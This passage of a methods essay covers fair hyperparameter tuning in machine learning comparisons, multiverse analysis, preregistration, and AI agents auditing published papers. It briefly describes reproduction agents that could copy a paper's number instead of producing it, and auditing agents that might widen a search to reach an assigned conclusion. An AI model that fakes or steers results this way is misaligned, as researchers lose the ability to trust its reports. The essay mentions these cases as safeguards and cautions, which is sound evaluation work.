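4. Draw $k$ pairs at random from the results, with replacement, recalculate the share, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of these shares is the confidence interval.
5. Conclude that A is better only if the bottom of the interval is above 0.5 and the top is above 0.75.

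The 0.5 limit excludes results that luck could explain, and the 0.75 limit excludes differences too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 by judgement, because it separated noise from published improvements reasonably well on their five tasks. In their simulations, the rule produced a false winner about 5 percent of the time and missed about 30 percent of the improvements that mattered. A common alternative, requiring the average gain to exceed a fixed threshold, missed about 90 percent of them even with 50 runs.

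The number of runs of each method depends on the true probability $\gamma$ that the team wants to detect. If $z_{\alpha}$ and $z_{\beta}$ are the normal-distribution cut-offs for the accepted rates of false positives and missed improvements, then

$$k \ge \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2}{6\,(\gamma - 0.5)^2}$$

With both rates at 5 percent, each cut-off is 1.645, which gives these numbers:

| True probability that A beats B | Runs needed of each method |
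|---|---|
| 0.55 | 722 |
| 0.60 | 181 |
| 0.75 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 12 |

Ten runs of each method are enough only if the true probability that A beats B is at least about 0.92. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, that corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations between the methods' average scores. Bouthillier and colleagues put the average published improvement at almost exactly that size, but the real improvements are probably smaller, because researchers tend to publish lucky results. Ten runs are therefore probably too few for a typical paper. With ten pairs, A has to win at least nine. If it wins eight, the interval runs from 0.5 to 1 and the rule gives no conclusion.

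The probability that one method beats another in a given run doesn't measure the size of the gain. A method that is 0.01 points better in every run has a probability of 1, so papers should report the average difference too. The probability also doesn't show whether the baseline was undertuned, and an undertuned baseline will lose in nearly every run.

### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis reports the result under every reasonable combination of choices instead of just one. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for psychology. It reanalysed data from a 2013 paper, which had reported that women's religiosity varied with fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. In the 2013 paper's first study, of 275 women, the p value was 0.012.

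To get that result, the original researchers had to decide which days of the cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate the next period, whether a woman who was "dating" one partner was single, and whom to leave out. Steegen and colleagues listed alternatives for each decision, taken where possible from the same researchers' other papers. Of the 180 combinations, 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120, about 6 percent, gave a significant result. That is close to the 5 percent expected if there were no effect, although the 120 analyses share the same data and so aren't independent tests.

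Bell and Kampman suggested in 2021 that machine learning researchers use multiverse analysis for hyperparameters, reporting results across all reasonable combinations of settings. Nobody can run every combination, however, because a hyperparameter such as the learning rate can take any value in a range. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) instead ran a sample of configurations and used a statistical model to predict the scores of the rest. Their method is related to Bayesian optimisation, but they chose each new batch of runs to reduce the model's total uncertainty as much as possible. An ordinary search would choose the runs most likely to score well, and so would reveal little about the other settings.

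They first applied it to the dispute over Adam and SGD with momentum, training VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The search varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and Adam's constant $\epsilon$ from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, while Adam did better below 0.001 and, less certainly, at very high rates. The learning rate accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the performance gap between the two optimizers, and $\epsilon$ for practically none.

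This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, who made SGD's advantage disappear by tuning $\epsilon$. But they used values of a million or more on this task, while the multiverse went no higher than 0.0001 and so didn't cover the disputed range.

Each comparison also used the same learning rate for both optimisers, although the same rate produces very different steps in the two. The results therefore show what happens if someone swaps one optimiser for the other without retuning. Someone who can tune wants to compare each optimiser at its own best rate, and Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimiser may then make little difference.

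Their second case was the claim that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data. They varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192 along with the learning rate, using three networks and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. After accounting for the learning rate, they found no consistent evidence of a penalty for large batches.

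The learning rate alone explained about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the batch size alone about 2 percent. Including their combined effects raised these figures to 19 and 15 percent, though with wide margins of error.

The statistical evidence for the interaction is weak. The data were only about 1.7 times as likely under a model with an interaction as under one without (a Bayes factor of 0.58), or 2.9 times as likely when the third image collection, on which every network failed, was left out. Bell and colleagues also excluded more than half of the 224 runs because those runs crashed or didn't fit their training data closely enough. The pattern on the two CIFAR collections is more convincing than the Bayes factor, since it was the same for all three networks.

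The experiments took 1,138 GPU hours in total and cost about $775. That is cheap for a paper on small image classifiers, but the cost grows with model size and the number of choices.

Bell and colleagues expected the objection that the search space is itself a choice. They reply that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a single point, and that critics can extend a stated range. This reply is reasonable, and their own study of Adam shows why the range may need extending.

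Gelman, a co-author of the 2016 paper, has since advised against taking multiverses too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman argue that they work best for criticising a study and reflecting on one's own choices. Multiverses have three weaknesses as a way of settling questions.

- **Researchers disagree about what to include.** One team ran a multiverse on teenagers' use of digital technology and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Another team doubted some of its choices, ran its own on the same data and found a substantial negative link for girls who used social media.
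- **The analyses may answer different questions.** A critic who reanalysed one multiverse found that most of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once the question was clear.
- **Readers treat shares as probabilities.** If 90 percent of the analyses agree, a reader tends to think the conclusion is 90 percent likely. But some analyses are better than others, and similar ones may all share the same mistake.

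The third problem is worse for hyperparameters, because nobody uses a configuration picked at random from a wide range. If SGD beats Adam in 70 percent of a search space, that percentage depends on how much of the space consists of learning rates nobody would keep. Showing where in the space each method does better is more useful than reporting the percentage.

### Sensitivity plots and shared settings

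A sensitivity plot shows how the score changes with one hyperparameter while the others stay at their chosen values. With six hyperparameters and five values of each, six plots take 25 runs, compared with 15,625 for a full grid.

The savings come from ignoring combinations, which matters when settings interact. Here are invented accuracies for a network whose learning rate should rise with the batch size, as in the second case above:

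| Learning rate | Batch of 32 | Batch of 320 | Batch of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 95% |

Suppose the team chose a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 320. Its two plots would use only the middle row and the middle column, and both would show 90, 95, 90. A reader would conclude that the network loses five points if either setting is off by a factor of ten. Someone with a large machine who wants a batch size of 3,200 would expect to lose five points, but could avoid this by raising the learning rate to 1. Someone who raised the batch size and lowered the learning rate would lose 35 points, which neither plot shows.

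One remedy is to retune the other settings at each value of the setting being studied and plot the best score. In this example, the learning-rate plot would then be flat at 95 percent. Printing this curve alongside the one with the other settings held fixed shows readers whether they can change a setting on its own or have to retune the rest. A team that has run a random search can approximate the retuned curve without more training by grouping its runs by learning rate, with the same number in each group, and plotting the best score in each.

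Authors also have to plot the right hyperparameter. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm on the Atari games. On the simulated robots, the most influential was the number of hidden units for one algorithm and the weight given to future rewards for another. Plotting only the learning rate for the robot tasks could make either of these two algorithms look stable when it isn't.

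None of these plots shows whether one configuration works on several tasks. To show this, a paper can report the two averages behind Adkins and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which are the average score when each task is tuned separately and the average score when all tasks share one configuration. If the team has already run the same configurations on every task, the shared average needs no extra training. The team should choose the shared configuration on some tasks and score it on others, because otherwise its score also benefits from selection.

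### What to report from ten runs, or one

A team with only ten training runs to compare two methods can't follow most of this advice. It should run five random hyperparameter configurations of each method, use a new seed for every run, and report all ten scores.

If the two methods are equally good over the search space and each has five scores, the new one will get the highest of the ten scores half the time, the top two 22 percent of the time, and all of the top five only once in 252 times. Ten scores are therefore enough to show a large difference, and a reader who sees all of them can judge whether there is one. The expected-performance curve should stop at two or three tries.

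Running one configuration of each method with five seeds is usually a worse use of ten runs. In the JumpStart study, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds for 92 percent of algorithm-dataset pairs, or 83 percent without the outliers. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about the same size. Five seeds are therefore a good use of the runs only when earlier work has found good settings for both methods on this task. Even then, five pairs of runs give little evidence, since a method that is no better will win all five about 3 percent of the time and four or more about 19 percent.

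A team can test more configurations with the same compute by searching with a smaller network or part of the data, then training the best few at full size. It should report this, because the configurations may rank differently at full size.

If even the final comparison has to use different tuning budgets, *Show Your Work* gives a rule for interpreting it. When the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tries won't reverse the result. When the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method, the budget or both. So if a new method tried five times beats an LSTM tuned 1,500 times, extra tuning can't explain the win, though luck in the final scores still could. If the new method loses, the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

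Some models are so expensive that nobody can afford more than one training run. The team can still claim that the model it trained reaches a certain score, but it can't estimate how much a second run would differ. Bouthillier and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply when nobody can retrain the models. The only variation the team can still measure comes from the test data.

Suppose two trained models answer the same 10,000 questions. Exactly one model is right on 600 of them, the first on 330 and the second on 270, so the first leads by 60 questions, or 0.6 percentage points. If the two were equally good, the lead would vary by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{600}$, or about 24 questions, so this lead is about 2.4 standard deviations. This is decent evidence that the first trained model is better on questions like these, but not that its training method is better, since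 another run of the same method might have produced a different model.

The team can also vary every choice made after training, such as the prompt, answer format and inference engine. Scoring one finished model in several of these ways takes very little compute compared with training it, and Pape and colleagues found that the choice of engine alone could change a score by many points. The team can use smaller versions of the model to make the sensitivity plots, as long as the paper gives the size of those models.

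### One study, reported badly and well

Suppose a team adds a new layer to an image classifier and compares the network with and without it. Everything here is invented. A bad results paragraph might read:

> Our layer achieves 94.2% accuracy, 2.3 points above the baseline's 91.9%. The improvement is consistent across seeds, and the method is robust to hyperparameter choice. These results confirm that the layer helps the network learn better features.

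The 94.2 is the best of 29 final runs on the test data. The baseline had only five tries, while the new method had 40. The paragraph doesn't say which hyperparameters the team varied or how far, and no experiment looked at the features. After giving the baseline the same 40 tries, the team could write:

> We drew 40 random configurations for the network with the layer and 40 without it, from the same search space: learning rate 0.0001 to 0.1 and weight decay 0.00001 to 0.01, both on a logarithmic scale, and batch size 64 to 512. The expected best validation accuracy after 1, 5 and 20 tries was 86.0%, 92.4% and 93.8% with the layer, and 81.3%, 91.9% and 93.9% without it. We chose one configuration of each network by validation accuracy, then trained both 29 times with paired seeds and data splits. Mean test accuracy was 93.6% with the layer and 93.5% without it (standard deviation 0.3 points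 for each). The network with the layer was more accurate in 17 of the 29 pairs, or 59% (95% interval 41% to 76%), so we cannot conclude that the layer improves a well-tuned network. For each network, we also chose a single configuration using two other image collections and tested it on three new ones. Mean accuracy was 91.8% with the layer and 89.5% without it. The layer therefore seems useful to people who can run only a few tries or who reuse settings. We did not vary the optimiser or network depth, and either might change this result.

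The search space can go in an appendix if the paper is too long, but the number of tries should stay next to the scores. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the baseline's 91.9 percent is the best it can do or just the best of five tries.

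## Disclosure, preregistration and checks on published papers

The rewritten paragraph about the invented image classifier is only as reliable as the team's account of its search. It gives 40 tries for each network, but a reader can't tell whether the team ran another 200 on its own network the month before. Authors can disclose more about a search, or publicly commit to a plan before starting the search. Outsiders can also check the paper after publication.

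### What an honest account of a search contains

Each item in this table helps readers notice a particular failure. The entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry | Failure it helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Search space and the reason for it | Learning rate 0.0001 to 0.1, because the best rates in earlier work on these images fell between 0.001 and 0.03 | A range that leaves out one method's best settings |
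| Number of tries | 40 for each network, after about 60 informal runs of the new one | Unequal tuning |
| Selection rule | Highest validation accuracy after the last pass through the data, averaged over three seeds | A lucky seed, or a lucky moment in training |
| Data used for selection | 5,000 validation images; we scored the test images once | Tuning on the test set |
| Discarded runs | 6 of 40 runs crashed, and we counted each as 10 percent accuracy | A method that often fails |
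| Baseline settings and their source | Tuned from scratch in the same search space | A baseline with copied or default settings |

A stated search space can still be a bad one, but other researchers can see what it left out. Wilson and colleagues had published their code and the learning rates they tried, so when Choi and colleagues got a different result for Adam, they could trace the disagreement to $\epsilon$.

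Even an approximate number of tries is useful. For the hypothetical classifier whose accuracy ranged from 94 to 99 percent, giving one method 100 tries and the other 40 creates an unfair advantage of less than a tenth of a percentage point, while giving them 100 and one creates an advantage of about 2.4 points. A reader who knows roughly how many runs each method had can judge whether the difference matters. Software can log every run automatically, although authors could still leave out the early ones.

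The selection rule matters because "we report the best result" could refer to the best configuration, the best seed or the best moment during training. If a team says it reported the best of ten seeds, a reader can adjust the score downward. In Picard's CIFAR-10 runs, the adjustment would be about 0.35 points.

Discarded runs can reverse a comparison. Suppose three quarters of method A's configurations score 94 percent, and the rest crash and leave a network that guesses, with 10 percent accuracy. Method B scores 90 percent whatever its settings. If the team drops the crashed runs, A looks four points better. But someone who tries one configuration of A can expect only

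$$0.75 \times 94 + 0.25 \times 10 = 73 \text{ percent}$$

A's expected best is 88.8 percent with two tries and 92.7 percent with three, and A is ahead only with the third. Authors can reasonably repeat a run that a power cut interrupted, but a run that failed because its loss grew without bound is a result and belongs in the count.

Readers of a typical comparison probably benefit most from knowing where the baseline's settings came from. In *The role of hyperparameters in machine learning models*, Arnold, Biedebach and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of classifier to find reports of electoral violence in tweets from three countries. They ran each one with its software's default settings and again after tuning. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged tweets that were relevant with the share of relevant tweets that the classifier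 found.

| Classifier | Ghana: default | Ghana: tuned | Philippines: default | Philippines: tuned | Venezuela: default | Venezuela: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.000 | 0.390 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| Random forest | 0.341 | 0.603 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.237 | 0.479 |
| Support vector machine | 0.381 | 0.727 | 0.357 | 0.561 | 0.080 | 0.465 |
| Convolutional network | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.356 | 0.500 | 0.319 | 0.304 |

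The classifier that was best with default settings was no longer the best after tuning in any country, and in the Philippines and Venezuela it fell to last. In Venezuela, a researcher who tuned only the random forest or only the support vector machine would have concluded that the tuned one was best. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise, since each cell is a single score.

Tuning also made the random forest much worse in the Philippines. Arnold and colleagues explain that its default settings happened to be closer to the best ones than the settings their search chose. Default settings therefore don't always hurt performance, but researchers have to tune the model to find out.

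### How often authors disclose their tuning

Arnold and colleagues also counted how often political science papers report this information. They searched three leading journals for papers published between January 2016 and October 2021 that used machine learning models with tunable hyperparameters, and found 64. Of these, 36 gave no hyperparameter values and 49 did not explain how they tuned them. Only 13 papers gave both the values and the tuning method, and 34 gave neither.

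They checked the papers and appendices but not the code, because reviewers don't usually see it, so some of the missing values may be in the code. They also point out that a paper without this information can still be correct.

Arnold and colleagues also argue that tuning isn't p-hacking, because researchers use the test data only once. But the 49 papers gave no account of the tuning that would let readers check this.

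Political scientists mostly apply existing methods, so authors at machine learning conferences may document their tuning better. The closest figures for those conferences cover other kinds of documentation. Snelleman and colleagues found that configurations were among the worst documented items in recent AI papers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) looked for the amount of computing needed to repeat one experiment from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, and could take the figure directly from the paper in only 20 cases.

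### Checklists

Authors who submit to NeurIPS have to fill in a checklist, answering yes, no or not applicable to each question and justifying the answer. One question in the 2025 version was whether the paper specified all the training and test details needed to understand the results, such as hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. Another was about error bars. Authors were also supposed to disclose whether the whole project had used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs.

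These questions touch on most of the items in the table, but not on whether the comparison was fair. A team could tune its own method 200 times, copy the baseline's settings from an old paper, report doing both, and truthfully answer yes.

Joelle Pineau and co-workers reported in 2021 on the first NeurIPS checklist, introduced in 2019. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. The rise can't be attributed to the checklist alone, because NeurIPS had also started a policy that encouraged authors to submit code, and AI researchers had already been sharing more code and data for some years. A rise in shared code is also weak evidence that authors describe their tuning any better.

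Reviewers rarely check the answers against the code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, built an AI system that does. It reads a paper's code, looks for evidence behind each claim, and then tries to refute its own findings. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. Of these, 87 had released code, and there were only 8 for which the system found code for every result it traced.

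The system reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most involved missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and the code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and another 8.3 percent trivial. The findings are therefore mostly reliable, though this review doesn't measure how many problems the system missed.

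### Preregistration when tuning is exploratory

Preregistration means publicly fixing hypotheses and methods before running an experiment. It seems a poor fit for hyperparameters, because the point of a search is to find values that nobody knows in advance. But researchers can fix the protocol for finding them. For the invented classifier, the team could register the following:

- The claim: with equal tuning, the network with the new layer is more accurate than the one without it.
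- The search space, and 40 random tries for each network.
- A rule for widening the space: if the best learning rate for either network is within a factor of two of the edge, extend the range tenfold in that direction for both and run 20 more tries of each.
- The treatment of crashed runs, the data for choosing configurations, and the data for the final score.
- The final test: 29 paired runs, and the result that would count against the claim.

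The third item shows that a fixed protocol can still respond to results, as Wilson and colleagues' search for a learning rate did.

Registering this plan would have stopped the team from giving its own network extra tries after a disappointing result, or from switching to another dataset without reporting the first. It would not have settled the dispute over Adam, because Wilson and colleagues could have registered their search, with $\epsilon$ at its default, and reached the same conclusion.

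In a 2019 commentary on models of human cognition, Steven MacEachern and Trisha Van Zandt objected to preregistering this kind of work. They argued that building a model is exploratory and depends on judgement, and that researchers who have to register the process will explore less and miss patterns in their data. They thought that publishing raw data and code would achieve most of the aims of preregistration.

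The objection is strong against preregistering the development of a method but much weaker against preregistering the final comparison, because a team can spend a year experimenting freely and write the protocol only when it is ready to test a claim. Publishing data and code is also a weaker substitute for preregistration in deep learning than it sounds. Anyone can rerun the code, but it contains the baseline settings the team chose and may not record the attempts it abandoned.

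Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried preregistration. Reviewers judged proposals before the authors had any results, and the authors then ran the proposed experiments. This removes the incentive to find a positive result, since a negative one can't lead to rejection. The main conferences did not adopt the format and still mostly judge papers with finished results.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes preregistration more narrowly, for behavioural experiments on language models. Many researchers now run these experiments, for example by giving models economic games or moral dilemmas. There is often no test set to hold back, because the experiment itself is the evaluation. Each extra variation takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds of prompts and models and report only one.

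To show the danger, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency to move an estimate towards a recently seen number. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected combinations that showed consistent anchoring in three models from different companies, which would have made the result look robust. The range alone exaggerates the problem, because even if every combination had the same true effect, the highest and lowest of 2,430 independent results would lie about 3.5 standard errors from the average.

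Vaccaro's template covers the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding answers and the statistical tests. Researchers also have to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A researcher who tried 15 prompts may have kept the one that produced the expected pattern, though they have not necessarily done anything wrong.

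Requiring teams to disclose pilot runs would suit ordinary deep learning papers too. A medical team has to recruit patients before it has any results, which is hard to do in secret. A machine learning team can run the whole experiment privately over a weekend, see which method performs best, and only then register its plan. The requirement doesn't prevent this, but a team would have to lie to hide it.

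Vaccaro also cites evidence that preregistered studies in the social and behavioural sciences report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. One would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, but the evidence is not conclusive, because more careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

### AI agents that rerun published papers

Checking a paper after publication used to take a person weeks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* attempted to reproduce 30 highly cited studies but dropped eight because the data or hardware was inaccessible. Of the studies that had shared both code and data, 86 percent were at least partly reproduced. AI agents have since made it possible to attempt reproductions of papers from whole conferences.

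In July 2026 the company SAI published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, another leading conference, from nearly 24,000 submissions. Its agents downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each claim. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that 104 papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 full reruns. Thirty-four papers had more than 40 percent of their claims reproduced, and eight had more than 80 percent reproduced.

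News accounts use different totals for these numbers. 机器之心 reports the 34 and eight as shares of the 105 reruns, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports them as shares of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The choice makes little difference, since eight is 8 percent of 105 and 9 percent of 92. More importantly, 程 describes the other 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, when the agents had simply confirmed no more than 40 percent of the claims in each.

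Some of the shortfall came from experiments that the agents never finished. The agents reproduced 28 to 30 percent of the median paper's claims, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed for inclusion. The median rose to between 42 and 50 percent when SAI left out experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had.

Other failures were clearly the authors' responsibility. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77 percent of the base model's parameters, but 6.31 percent had been trained in the released model. Another paper had a table of scores from a judge model that appeared nowhere in its code. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

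Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger and less uniform effort that followed the same conference, a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. It rated 266 papers, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single agent's failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

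Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM to measure the agents as much as the papers. For each of its 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the procedure is:

1. Pick the cheapest experiment in the paper that still supports its central claim, and record the published score and how close a rerun has to come.
2. Give the agent the paper, whatever its authors released, the target score and an allowance of computing time. The agent has to work out the settings for itself.
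3. Let the agent install the software, fix errors and run the experiment.
4. Have a separate language model trace the agent's number back to the run that produced it. An agent that copies the number from the paper scores zero.

Four agents each tried to reproduce each of the 100 papers once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Success depended on what the authors had shared. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of the 34 papers with code, data and trained weights, 9 of the 33 with code and data but no weights, and 4 of the 33 without code.

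The low total doesn't mean that most of the papers are wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues had checked by hand that the first group's files were available, yet every agent failed on most of those papers. Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing allowance on average. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. None of the four was among the strongest models of the time, and a better agent would probably reproduce more.

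### Why a rerun does not test sensitivity

Most of these checks test whether an experiment, rerun the original way, gives the published number. One RECLAIM target comes from a paper that claims a new way of tuning prompts improves on existing ones. The agent succeeds if it gets 79.42 percent accuracy, within a tolerance, on a set of satellite images. It doesn't have to run any competing method, so it could succeed even if the paper's claim were false because of an undertuned baseline.

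Running the baseline as well doesn't help if it uses the authors' settings, as the digit example showed. The next table compares three kinds of check.

| Problem in the paper | Rerun the authors' code | Keep the settings, use new seeds and new test data | Retune both methods, then use new seeds and new test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing code or a misreported number | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
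| Lucky seed | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Tuning on the test set | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Undertuned baseline | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Search space that favours one method | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it only if the new space is wide enough |

Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Reading the code can reveal things that a rerun misses. An agent might find a line that keeps the version of a network with the best test score, or a settings file that gives the baseline the library's default learning rate. Either would be a good reason to spend money on retuning.

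### What an audit that varies the settings would need

Such an audit would need working training code for both methods and a claim that names them and the conditions under which one is better. Before seeing any results, the auditor should register a search space, an equal number of tries for each method, and a rule for what counts as a reversal. Otherwise, an auditing agent biased toward finding a flaw could widen the search until the baseline wins, much as Miao and colleagues' agents found support for their assigned beliefs.

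Economists have already automated similar checks. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied a language model to the published data and code of 4,452 articles. The workflow repeats the original calculations, compares the results with the published findings and runs an automated sensitivity analysis. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78 percent), but a discrepancy in an appendix table need not affect an article's conclusion.

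Economics articles are much easier to check than deep learning papers, because repeating a typical calculation costs little. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that fully rerunning an ICML oral paper once costs a median of about $8,900 at public cloud prices. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Rerunning the whole median paper with 25 configurations would cost over $220,000.

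Auditing one small experiment per paper is far cheaper. RECLAIM allows at most 96 hours on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, which comes to $192 at RECLAIM's rate of $2 an hour. Running 25 configurations of each of two methods would therefore cost at most $9,600, but the result would apply only to the small experiment.

An auditor with less money could start by tuning only the baseline's learning rate. Trying five values would cost at most $960 at the same price. If the best of them, chosen on validation data, matches the new method's test score, the claimed gain has disappeared. If the baseline still scores lower, the auditor has ruled out only the simplest explanation, a poorly chosen learning rate, and the other hyperparameters could still explain the gap.

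People could do this work too, but few get credit for it. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) is an official track at NeurIPS this year. Its organisers invited papers that test whether findings reproduce and whether they generalise, and accepted 16.
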